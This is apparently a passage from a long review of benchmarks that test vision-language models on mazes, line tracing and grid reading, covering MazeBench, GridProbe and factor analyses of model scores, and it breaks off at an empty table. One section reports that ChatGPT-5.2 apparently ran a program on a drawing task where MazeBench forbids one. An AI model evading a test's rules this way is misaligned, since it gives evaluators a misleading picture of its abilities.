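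The token limit also leaves more room than the paper's account suggests. With 35% to 55% of the tiles as walls, a 20 × 20 maze has at most 260 open cells. Copying the grid might take 800 tokens and numbering the open cells about ten tokens each, for a total of roughly 3,400. An efficient breadth-first search would fit well within the limit, so if GPT-5.5 was searching in text, it probably backtracked and rechecked a lot. Some failures may also come from misread walls, because the tiles are only 51 pixels wide, compared with 79 in a 13 × 13 maze. Running the same ten mazes with a higher limit would show how many failures are due to the limit.

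### Whether a written search counts as passing

Rodríguez Salgado argues that high scores are "evidence only that a model can eventually produce the correct answer" within a given budget. On this view, people trace the path with their eyes and recognise dead ends at a glance, without listing the options, so a test that a model can pass by brute force does not measure spatial understanding.

No people took MazeBench, so the study has no data to support the claim behind this contrast, that people solve a 20 × 20 maze in seconds. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments going back to the 1980s in which people followed curves with their eyes. Their attention moved along the curve bit by bit, and the task got harder as curves became longer or more cluttered. Needing more tokens for larger mazes therefore doesn't set models apart from people, whose effort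 also grows.

A maze test scores the exit reached, and its rules don't specify a method. A person who works backwards from the exit or shades in dead ends with a pencil is using a strategy, not cheating. Porteus wanted his mazes to measure planning, and a search that keeps track of what it has tried is a form of planning, so GPT-5.5 passes by that standard.

The reply justifies the score itself, but not the conclusions that psychologists draw from a person's score. A person who avoids every blind alley has probably looked ahead, because people can't number 200 cells in their heads. A model can number them all, so it doesn't need foresight. Whether this difference matters depends on the next task. Copying and searching should work equally well for other pictures that divide neatly into cells, as long as the model knows the rules in advance. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language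 Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models on mazes with mechanisms they had to discover by acting, since even a perfect copy of the grid doesn't show what a switch does. Two frontier models succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts and never solved a maze that contained a switch.

### The same maze in different formats

If models solve mazes as text, the format of the text should matter. In the workshop paper *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two formats on 50 mazes of each size. One was an adjacency list, which names every pair of connected cells, such as (0,0) and (0,1). The other was an array of characters, with "#" for walls and "." for open floor, which they call a "visual grid" although it contains no image. The table gives the percentage of correct paths when models were prompted to think step by step.

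| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

Gemini's drop from 86% to 34% thus reflects a difference between two text formats and does not measure its ability to read images. For the 4 × 4 maze above, the list would have ten entries, and a search could read each cell's neighbours directly from it. With the character grid, the model has to work out which symbol is above or below another by counting positions in separate rows. When Li and colleagues gave Gemini the list format and asked it to compare distances, it wrote out a breadth-first search step by step.

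They conclude that the models lack a robust internal map of the maze, since such a map wouldn't depend on the format. That may be right, but the grid scores look odd. Four models from four companies scored near 30% on the smallest mazes, and Gemini scored 34% both with and without step-by-step instructions. A shared ceiling could come from the way the grids were made or scored. The mazes contain loops, which can allow more than one valid path, yet only an exact match with the stored path counted as correct. In the paper's sample grid, walls completely block the exit, so the maze has no solution. That may just be a careless illustration, but it is a reason to check the test items before drawing conclusions about the models.

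Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, built a larger benchmark of 1,050 mazes and compared four formats on the smaller mazes: a description in words, a list of the open cells' coordinates, a character map and a picture. The table shows the percentage of 150 mazes in which each model reached the goal without an illegal move.

| Format | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
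| Words | 9 | 53 | 18 |
| Coordinates | 15 | 70 | 17 |
| Character map | 14 | 30 | 2 |
| Picture | 0 | 5 | 17 |

The picture row is informative only for GPT-4o, which solved no mazes in that format. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B are text models, and the paper doesn't explain how they received images. With text input, DeepSeek scored 40 points higher using coordinates than using the map, while GPT-4o did equally badly with both, so the format that works best for one model may not work best for another.

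Maze sizes aren't comparable between these studies either. Jiang and colleagues count only the open cells across, so their 10 × 10 maze is a 21 × 21 array once the walls are included, about the size of the hardest mazes in MazeBench. None of the three chat models they tested solved more than 6% of mazes that size, even when given the maze as coordinates.

Much of these older models' difficulty was in keeping track of where they had been. After entering a dead end, they backed out and found another branch in at most 2% of cases. Jiang and colleagues then had a simple program walk the corridors, retreat from dead ends and tell the model when it was at a junction. GPT-4o's success rate on 7 × 7 mazes rose from 2% to 94%. When the program only walked the corridors, without handling dead ends or announcing junctions, the success rate was 8%. This fits the idea that reasoning models improved so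 much on mazes because they can keep a written record of where they have been.

### Drawing the route or declaring that none exists

In January 2026, researchers tried to avoid symbolic answers, such as lists of moves, by asking four chat services to draw the route on the maze in blue or say that none existed. They used 20 mazes, half of them blocked, and showed each one five times with an English prompt and five times with a Croatian one.

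ChatGPT-5.2 was right in 99% of the English trials and all of the Croatian ones. Gemini 3 was right in 3% and 2%, and Grok and GPT-4o were never right. Always answering "no route" would have scored 50%, so the other three evidently tried to draw a path whether or not one existed. Grok's lines crossed walls in 96% of trials, and Gemini often returned a picture of a different maze.

These failures may reflect limits in image generation more than in route finding, since a service could find the path and still be unable to draw it without redrawing the maze. ChatGPT-5.2's success is also hard to attribute to visual ability. Its response described separating black pixels from white ones and running a breadth-first search over the white ones, and its paths hugged the walls, as the shortest path through a wide corridor tends to do. It had probably run a program, which MazeBench forbids. Asking for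 a drawing therefore didn't prevent the model from converting the maze to symbols, this time on a much finer grid of pixels.

### Following a line that has no cells

A test of the visual skill itself needs a path that is hard to write down as a grid. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) uses wiring diagrams. The model sees a circuit board wired to between four and ten components and must name the one at the end of a given wire. In one version, every wire has its own colour, so the model can match the two ends without following the wire. In another, all the wires are the same colour.

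When all the wires were the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 27% of the time, compared with about 16% for random guessing. One person who took a version with five wire colours scored 99.5%. Each additional crossing roughly halved the odds that OpenAI's o4-mini would be right, as expected if it was trying to follow the wire and getting lost. But the models also did worse when the component was farther from the port, as expected if they just picked a nearby component. Berman and Deng leave open whether the strongest models trace lines badly or use clever shortcuts. The final version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, reports that GPT-5 also failed.

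Models from 2026 do better. In *TraversalBench*, Petrova, Chen and Soljačić (2026) drew a single winding line with coloured symbols at its corners and asked models to list the symbols in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the entire sequence right in 82% of pictures, GPT-5.4 in 78% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13%. Accuracy held up well until the line first crossed itself, then dropped sharply. Petrova and colleagues therefore suggest that the models can follow paths but lose their place where two continuations look plausible.

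GPT-5.4 apparently achieved its result without using reasoning tokens, whereas it solved only 12 of 100 mazes without reasoning. It can evidently follow a line for a fair distance without first describing the picture, although writing the symbols in order is a kind of step-by-step record. Solving a maze also requires choosing between branches, which following a single line doesn't.

Hong and colleagues removed the crossings by drawing wires that never touch. The wires are all the same colour, and the model lists the coloured dots along one of them. They also drew spirals with eight dots each, varying how tightly the line was wound but not its length. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers without reasoning.

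| | Wires | Loose spiral | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 100 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 96.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 94.7 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.5 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.5 | 43.7 | 0 |

On tight spirals, most of the models' errors, except Gemini's, were jumps to the neighbouring turn. Doubling the pictures' resolution didn't help much, so small drawings are an unlikely cause. The ten people had 20 seconds per picture and took an average of 11.3 seconds on the tight spirals, including the time to click eight coloured buttons.

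Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on tight spirals by 55.5 points, far more than it helped most other models. The gain may come from a change of method that appears in its visible reasoning. GPT-5.4 described the line from dot to dot on loose spirals, but it divided tight ones into rings and worked out how they joined. Kimi K3 estimated a centre and sorted the dots by their distance from it. Both models turned the picture into geometry they could handle in words, much as Claude turned mazes into rows of tiles. The strategy can therefore work without a grid, but it can use many more tokens. GPT-5.4 used an average of 501 reasoning tokens for a loose spiral and 3,443 for a tight one, even though the tight spiral's line wasn't longer and had the same number of dots.

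*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) suggests that more reasoning isn't always enough for a model to succeed. Its 17 tasks, with five pictures each, are meant to require repeated looks at the image, and one group of them involves following a path. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 got 9 of the 85 pictures right, while three people averaged 96%. The same model solved 96 of MazeBench's 100 core mazes, though the exam total includes counting and other tasks, so it doesn't measure line following alone.

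## GridProbe: finding the step at which maze solving fails

A model can choose a wrong route through a maze because it misreads a wall, mistakes the starting cell, loses its place partway or searches badly. MazeBench scores only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues built GridProbe, the November 2026 benchmark described in *Lost in the Grid*, to test these steps one at a time. They then retrained some of the models to check whether the weakest step was what limited their performance.

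### Four questions about a board

GridProbe turns Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto goals, into a maze game by removing the boxes. Each maze is a square board with a wall around its edge, drawn with small tile pictures on a canvas 768 pixels wide. The model also gets every board as text, with one character per cell. The prompts for the two formats differ only in how they describe the input.

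The board below is an invented example of the smallest size, 6 × 6.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | wall | wall | wall | wall | wall | wall |
| Row 2 | wall | player | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| Row 3 | wall | wall | floor | wall | floor | wall |
| Row 4 | wall | floor | floor | floor | floor | wall |
| Row 5 | wall | floor | wall | wall | exit | wall |
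| Row 6 | wall | wall | wall | wall | wall | wall |

The four probes ask the following:

- Recognition: what does the cell with the magenta dot contain? If the dot is in row 4, column 3, the answer is "floor". There are four possible contents, so the chance level is 25%.
- Localization: in which row and column is the dot? Here the answer is [4, 3], and a random cell is right less than 3% of the time. In a second version, row and column numbers run along the edges of the board.
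- Single-step prediction: what happens if the player moves down? The model gives the player's position before and after the move and says whether the move is an ordinary step, a bump into a wall or an arrival at the exit. Here it is a bump. The score counts only the type of outcome, which has a chance level of 33%.
- State tracking: where is the player after each of 5, 10, 15 or 20 moves? "Right, down, down" leads to [2, 3], [3, 3] and [4, 3]. The score counts the final position. The board always has row and column numbers, so that weak localization does less damage to the tracking score.

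An early mistake can make a later answer wrong even when the model applies the rule correctly. For example, a model that places the player one column too far to the right, at [2, 3], will predict an ordinary step down, because the cell below [2, 3] is floor.

The model also attempts complete mazes, either by writing out the whole route at once in the single-turn version or by making up to three moves at a time in the interactive version and seeing the new board before it continues. Any route counts if it reaches the exit within three times the length of the shortest one, so the limit in the example is 18 moves. Bumping into a wall uses a move but doesn't end the attempt. These rules are more lenient than MazeBench's, which accept only a shortest path.

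### Visual cost and the order of the checks

For each task, Zhang and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy with pictures from its accuracy with text:

visual cost = accuracy from text − accuracy from images

They then assign the model one main bottleneck by going through three checks in order:

1. Rules. The model has this bottleneck if its single-step accuracy from text is not clearly above a threshold. On the mazes the threshold is 66.7%, the highest score possible for a model that never predicts a bump.
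2. Perception. A model that passes the first check has this bottleneck if it has a clear visual cost on recognition or localization, and also on interactive solving.
3. Planning. All remaining models get this label.

"Clearly" means that the 95% confidence interval excludes the threshold or zero. The state-tracking score plays no part in the checks.

### What seven models solved

GridProbe has 225 mazes, on boards from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10. The table gives the percentage that each model solved.

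| Model | Single-turn, image | Single-turn, text | Interactive, image | Interactive, text | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.3 | 82.2 | 99.6 | 96.4 | planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8 | 98.7 | 100 | 100 | planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13.8 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 84.4 | perception |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.2 | 28.4 | 8.9 | 65.8 | rules |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 15.6 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 14.2 | rules |
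| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.9 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 5.8 | rules |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 | rules |
| Random moves | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | |

The GPT-6.1 in the table is GPT-6.1 Sol. It costs a fifth as much per token as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts it one point below Astra on an index of general capability. Even without Astra, these mazes leave almost no room for improvement, since GPT-6.1 missed one of the 225 in the interactive version and Gemini missed none.

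That makes the "planning" label odd for Gemini, which has no interactive failures to explain. It got the label because it passed the other two checks. The label has better support on Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, whereas every move in a maze can be undone. In Sokoban, 131 of the two models' 140 failed interactive games ended with such a push.

GPT-6.1 failed 24 mazes when it had to write the whole route at once from a picture. The cause may be planning, but it may also be tracking, since the model gave the right final position in only 87.5% of the tracking items with pictures. It solved nearly all the mazes when it could see the board again after every three moves. But seeing the board again helps a model that has lost its place as well as one that needs to correct a bad plan, so the improvement doesn't show which problem caused the failures. Because the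 checks ignore tracking, they would also give the "planning" label to a model that can plan but loses its place.

### How one model loses its place

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, is the only one of the seven models with the "perception" label. The table shows its results from single cells to complete routes. The last column is from the training experiment described in the next part.

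| Task on the mazes | Image (%) | Text (%) | Image, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 56.2 | 79.2 | 98.3 |
| Localization | 27.1 | 77.5 | 95.4 |
| Single step: starting position | 38.7 | 89.3 | 99.7 |
| Single step: outcome | 71.0 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Tracking: final position | 59.8 | 72.3 | 78.3 |
| Solving, single-turn | 13.8 | 48.9 | 67.1 |

The model loses about 50 points on each of the two questions that ask only for a position. Printing row and column numbers along the edges raises its localization accuracy from 27.1% to 77.9%, about the same as its accuracy from text. The numbers don't change how the cells look, so the main difficulty seems to be counting rows and columns.

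The localization probe works the same way on Sokoban boards, and the errors there fit this explanation. Accuracy fell from 40.4% on 6 × 6 boards to 8.8% on 12 × 12 boards, which have more cells to count. On boards drawn in the standard style, 47% of the wrong answers named a cell directly next to the right one. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the board, that figure would be at most about 11%.

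Earlier studies found similar problems. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five models could not count the rows and columns of chess, Go, Sudoku and xiangqi boards. *Game-RL* (2025) found in its error analysis that models had particular difficulty with pictures that lacked row and column indicators. SPACE also used (row, column) answers, but as multiple-choice options, which require less counting.

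Counting is a more likely cause of the errors in GridProbe than the answer format. The format is the same with and without the printed numbers, and a model that reaches 77.9% with them can evidently write a row and a column. Format did matter in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which found that accuracy fell when models had to answer with pixel coordinates, while putting the same coordinates in the question lowered it by only 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

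The numbers also raised the share of mazes the model solved in a single turn from 13.8% to 38.7%, which closes 71% of the gap to text. Someone who follows a corridor by eye doesn't need to know that it runs along row 4, so the gain suggests that the model plans its route in coordinates, much as Claude did when it copied MazeBench pictures into text.

Even a strong model can miscount cells when the drawing has fewer visual cues. GPT-6.1 located 97.5% of the marked cells on mazes in the standard style, but only 43.3% on mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines. Adding row and column numbers to the flat-colour mazes raised its accuracy to 88.8%.

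### Training the model to read boards

If misreading the board holds Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking back, teaching it to read boards should also improve its routes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20,000 questions about pictures of new Sokoban boards. In 60% of the questions, the model must name the object in a marked cell and give the cell's position. In the rest, it must either say what a given cell contains or copy the board as text. None of the questions involves a move, a rule or a route, and none shows a maze.

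The training changed only the image encoder and the network that connects it to the language model, so any improvement had to come from the vectors the language model received.

Single-turn maze success from pictures rose from 13.8% to 67.1% overall, and from 8% to 51% on the longest third of the mazes. These gains are much stronger evidence than the probe scores alone because they show that better reading is enough to produce better routes with the same language model. The training material also mattered. When the researchers trained the same parts of the model on 20,000 Sokoban levels with their solutions, the model solved only 11.1% of the mazes.

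The experiment doesn't isolate counting, though, because recognition also rose, from 56.2% to 98.3%. The printed row and column numbers had raised maze success only to 38.7%, and some of the further gain to 67.1% probably came from telling walls and floor apart more accurately.

Training on the same 20,000 questions was also meant to show that better reading doesn't help a model with a different bottleneck. Afterward, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct located every marked cell in the Sokoban pictures, up from 11.2%. But its single-step accuracy stayed at 20.7%, about chance for Sokoban's five outcomes, and it solved almost no levels.

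The comparison is harder to interpret than it looks, because the Instruct model's training changed the language model and the connecting network but not the image encoder. The solving result is also weak evidence, since this model had solved no Sokoban levels from text either. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the model did on mazes after the training.

The checks also implied that reading practice would not help Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking solve Sokoban levels, which was a similarly safe prediction. With practice, the model's localization rose from 16.7% to 92.1%, but its interactive success rose only from 0.9% to 1.8%. However, it had solved just 3.1% of the levels from text, so even perfect reading might have added only about two points.

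### Other people's mazes

Zhang and colleagues also tried the trained Qwen model on mazes they hadn't designed. They generated 150 with maze-dataset, a public program that carves narrow corridors with dead ends and a single route to the exit. They drew these mazes once with tile pictures from the training boards and once with a new set called Meadow. The table also includes the general picture test MMStar and mazes from *VSP* (2025), an earlier benchmark that tries to separate perception from reasoning.

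| Test, with pictures | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| maze-dataset, familiar tiles | 10.7 | 64.0 |
| maze-dataset, Meadow tiles | 8.0 | 16.7 |
| VSP mazes | 49.3 | 17.5 |
| MMStar | 73.2 | 56.0 |

With familiar tiles, the model did about as well on average from pictures as from text (64.7%), but the results differed by route length. On the 74 mazes with routes of up to eight moves, it solved 85.1% from pictures and 73.0% from text. On the 23 mazes with routes of at least 18 moves, it solved 17.4% from pictures and 65.2% from text, so most of the disadvantage of pictures remained on long routes.

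The Meadow result fits least well with the claim that row-and-column indexing is the main visual problem. Localization on these mazes rose from 17.5% to 87.5%, as high as with text input, but the model failed five out of six mazes. Zhang and colleagues explain that solving a maze also requires telling wall tiles from floor tiles along the whole route. Small recognition errors compound, as they do under VisFactor's all-or-nothing scoring. If a route depends on 20 cells, a model that reads about 98% of individual cells correctly will get all 20 right 67% of the time, and one that reads about 90% correctly will do so 12% of the time.

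A probe that asks about one cell can therefore make a model's reading look better than it is. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about multimodal benchmarks, which often don't require a model to read out everything in the picture. Its test has the model turn a complete colour grid into a matrix of numbers.

The model did worse on the VSP mazes after the training because it had become worse at reading their cells, with accuracy falling from 73.3% to 40.0%. Its planning had not declined, since it solved 98.0% of the mazes from text before the training and 98.5% after. The training had adapted the image encoder to GridProbe's style of drawing at the expense of others, including the pictures in MMStar. Zhang and colleagues present the training as a way to test a diagnosis, and it worked for that purpose, but it did more harm than good to the model's perception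 of images in other styles.

### A rules label that the mazes contradict

The exact threshold chosen for the first check hardly affects the labels. On the mazes, the four models labeled "rules" had single-step scores between 20.0% and 39.7% from text, and the other three scored at least 87.0%. Any threshold from about 46% to 83% would have produced the same labels, even allowing for the confidence intervals.

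It is more doubtful that the single-step probe measures something the mazes require. InternVL3.5-8B scored 39.0% on it, close to chance, yet solved 65.8% of the mazes interactively from text, compared with 7.1% for random moves. The interactive version is forgiving, since bumps do little harm and the model soon sees the result of its moves. Even so, a model that couldn't apply the rules at all should not have done this well.

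InternVL solved only 8.9% of mazes from pictures, a drop of 56.9 points, compared with 37.7 points for the model labeled "perception". Its localization score also dropped by 22.0 points when it worked from pictures, so it would have been labeled "perception" if that check had come first. The "rules" label implies that reading practice won't help InternVL solve mazes, while the drop suggests that it could help a great deal. Giving InternVL this practice would test the two predictions, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train this model.

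Three of the four "rules" models could apply the rules when the researchers described the two cells ahead of the player in words and left out the Sokoban board. They predicted between 89.0% and 98.3% of the outcomes correctly. Their errors came from finding those cells on a board, even one given as text. The fourth model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, failed even when the cells were described in words.

The label also depends on whether a model reasons before it answers. Three of the four models answered directly. Qwen3-8B, a related text-only model, scored 85.7% on Sokoban's single-step questions with reasoning switched on and 22.3% with it switched off, so it would pass the rules check only with reasoning on.

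Assigning a single bottleneck also assumes that one step matters more than the rest. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) offers some support for treating the steps separately. Across 13 models, scores for reading a game's screen and for choosing a strategy had a rank correlation of only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.75. *Denser Input, Worse Agent* instead attributes the performance gap between picture and text inputs in another spatial task to two bottlenecks that make each other worse: poor perception of object orientation, and an understanding of the scene that drifts from turn to turn.

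### What text changes besides vision

Visual cost uses the text score to estimate what a model could achieve if it saw the board perfectly. This estimate can be too low because text has its own difficulties. GPT-6.1 did better from pictures than from text on single steps (98.0% against 87.0%) and on single-turn solving (89.3% against 82.2%). After its training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 67.1% of the mazes from pictures and 52.0% from text.

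The text version of the recognition probe is harder than it needs to be, because a second grid marks the cell and the model has to line up the two grids. When Zhang and colleagues instead put brackets around the cell in the Sokoban board, the five open-weight models gained between 20 and 58 points. The original format therefore understates how much worse the models recognize cells in images than in text.

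Text can also be easier for a reason largely unrelated to avoiding images. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, asked three models to copy 15 × 15 grids from pictures. In one set, dots stood for empty cells and # signs for filled ones. In the other, the filled cells were plain black squares. The score, F1, combines the share of reported filled cells that are correct with the share of actual filled cells that the model found.

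| Model | Typed symbols (F1, %) | Black squares (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

Both sets went through the image encoder, so the difference can't come from using images alone. Adding grid lines to the squares raised Claude's score by only 3 points. Some of the drop in scores that GridProbe found between text and images may therefore come from replacing familiar characters with tile pictures. Showing the models a picture of the text board would help to separate this effect from the effect of using images.

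Subtracting the visual score from the text score can also mislead, because a low text score limits the possible loss, as it did for Claude on SPACE's mazes. Zhang and colleagues report that with visual input Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking loses 7.6 points on single-turn Sokoban and 37.7 on interactive mazes, and conclude that hard planning had been hiding its poor perception. But the model scored only 8.9 on the text version of single-turn Sokoban, so it could not have lost more than that. As a share of the text score, the loss is 85% on single-turn Sokoban and 45% on interactive mazes, so by that measure poor perception does less damage when planning is easy.

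### Small boards with known rules

Without the outer wall, GridProbe's largest mazes have 64 cells, and their shortest routes have between 2 and 17 moves. Random moves solve about one maze in fourteen. The mazes are hard enough to find out why a weak model fails, but too easy to distinguish the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues report no human baseline.

The mazes in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* are larger, up to 14 × 14, and the model has to discover how keys and switches work. Text helped a lot there too. In trial runs, three models each attempted 15 separate mazes. Together they succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when a description accompanied the picture, and in 5 without it. The main test used pictures alone. Of its 15 mazes without switches, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, including some that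 required more than 75 actions.

In all eight of its failures on those mazes, Claude got stuck repeating an action that had no effect, mostly trying to pick up a key from the next cell when it had to stand on the key first. Long routes and misread walls don't seem to explain these failures. Only 2% of Claude's forward moves in the whole test ran into a wall. GridProbe has no probe for this kind of failure, because its prompts explain the rules in advance.

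## Whether these scores predict other visual abilities

GPT-5.5's 96 solved mazes would matter more if they showed that the model could also read a floor plan or guide a robot arm. Inferring good reasoning about images in general from good scores on line, search or maze items takes three assumptions:

1. The model solved the items by making out what was in the pictures.
2. Models that do well on such items also tend to do well on other visual tasks.
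3. A shared ability causes this tendency, so it will hold for new models and new tasks.

Psychologists have long found that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, so someone who does well on one will probably do better than average on another. John Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies arranged abilities in layers, with a general ability at the top and broad ones below it, such as fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Because of these correlations, a short test can help predict how well a person will do on tasks it doesn't contain. Models may show the same pattern, but researchers have to test models to find out, because a developer can train a model heavily for one kind of task and neglect another.

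### One factor behind ten text benchmarks

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, looked for such a pattern in the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. They used factor analysis, which tries to explain many scores with a few hidden factors. With a single factor and standardised scores, the equation is

score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *λⱼ* × *gᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

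Here *gᵢ* is the model's standing on the factor, *λⱼ* is the benchmark's loading, and *eᵢⱼ* is what the factor doesn't explain. The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains. Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives the correlation that the factor predicts between them.

The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a science test. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, had a loading of 0.926, so the predicted correlation between science and programming is 0.943 × 0.926 = 0.87. The average predicted correlation over all pairs is about 0.75. The factor accounts for 75% of the total variation, and a comparison with random data did not support adding a second factor. A factor on which every test loads this strongly is a general factor, which Haznitrama and colleagues call "general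 capability".

However, none of the ten benchmarks tests vision. They cover science, mathematics, programming, long documents, following instructions and using software. The result is good evidence that a model's programming score predicts its science score, but it provides no evidence about how well the model perceives angles.

Nor does a general factor have to be an ability. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Training effort could play the part of age for models. Suppose two skills have nothing in common, but each correlates at 0.9 with the amount of computing power spent on training. The two skills will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The partial correlation, which holds training effort *C* constant, removes the illusion:

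*r*(AB, given C) = (*r*(AB) − *r*(AC) × *r*(BC)) / √((1 − *r*(AC)²)(1 − *r*(BC)²))

With these numbers it is zero. If a company chose to improve only one of the skills, they would no longer improve together. Training data can have the same effect as scale, since a developer that collects a lot of material for mathematics probably collects a lot for programming too. Successive models from one company also share data and methods, so 156 models are weaker evidence than 156 unrelated people would be.

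Larger models may not be better at basic vision. *KidVis* (2026) tested 20 models on ten simple visual tasks that children of six or seven can do, and found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. The children averaged 95.32 and GPT-5 averaged 67.33. Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, report that larger models tend to do better on eight tasks modelled on intelligence tests, but their evidence is thin. Average accuracy was 24% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 29% for the 32-billion-parameter version, with a chance level of 23%. More than half of that rise came from one task, judging how a flat pattern folds up into a solid.

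Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten multimodal models NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores across the set correlated at 0.86 with their averages on general benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of one test, Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a 3 × 3 array of figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, scored highest on the picture version with 49%, while GPT-5 got 28%. People average 81%, and guessing among eight options gives 12.5%.

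Ten models are too few to settle the matter, since an observed correlation of 0.09 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. The result does show that the general factor can't be assumed to extend to pictures without checking.

### Visual scores that come apart

*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) offers a better way to check. Its SpatialGen-Bench has 470 items in 14 spatial tasks, which Wang, Yao and colleagues selected from public benchmarks and inspected by hand. The table gives percentage scores for people and for three of the 20 models that answered in text.

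| Task | People | GPT-5.4 | Cosmos3-Nano | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 83.3 | 83.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Planning a robot arm's path | 90.0 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Direction an object faces | 92.5 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 10.0 |
| Comparing sizes | 97.1 | 74.3 | 91.4 | 94.3 |
| Judging from another viewpoint | 91.4 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 20.0 |

GPT-5.4 equals people at navigation but falls 60 points short of them at taking another viewpoint. The navigation task has 30 items and the viewpoint task has 35, so the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.4 are wide (roughly 66% to 93% and 19% to 48%), but the difference between its two scores is real. Cosmos3-Nano, a model from NVIDIA, matches people at planning a path but gets fewer than a quarter of the navigation items right. InternVL3.5-8B compares sizes almost as well as people do but can rarely tell which way an object faces.

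The complete results allow a rough version of the test that the factor analysis left out. Across the 20 models, the average correlation between two of the 14 tasks is 0.14, compared with about 0.75 for the text benchmarks. Noise explains part of the difference. On the viewpoint task, for instance, luck alone would give the scores of equally able models a standard deviation of about 7 points. The actual standard deviation is only 6, so these scores wouldn't be expected to correlate with anything. Among the six tasks on which the models differ most, the average correlation is a moderate 0.39, about half that of the text benchmarks, and training effort could account for some of it too.

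Most of these models are small, and Wang and colleagues had all of them answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.4 solved most of MazeBench's mazes only when it could reason first, so its 31% on viewpoints may understate what it can do with reasoning. People answered the same items with no such restriction on thinking.

*BabyVision* (2026) shows similar unevenness among larger models. Its 388 questions, of 22 types, cover visual discrimination, tracking, spatial understanding and simple patterns, and children between 3 and 12 can solve them with little or no use of language. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, Gemini got 83.3% on tracing lines through intersections, where most other models scored zero, while no model scored above 20.5% on counting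 stacked blocks. The percentages are rough because there are fewer than 18 questions per type on average, but the gap of more than 60 points between Gemini's scores on these two tasks is too large to be explained by that.

Two tests of nearly the same skill can also give different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a slightly later model, could usually follow TraversalBench's winding lines, much as its predecessor could follow the lines in *BabyVision*, yet it scored zero on VisFactor's tangled wires. Differences in the scoring and the drawings may explain some of this gap, but a psychologist would still be surprised to see it in a person.

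### What a large gain on one test brings with it

Comparing successive models shows whether abilities improve together. The model card that Alibaba's Qwen team published in August 2026 has scores for a new small model, two predecessors and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Where the card distinguishes between picture-test scores with and without a code interpreter, the table gives the scores without one.

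| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
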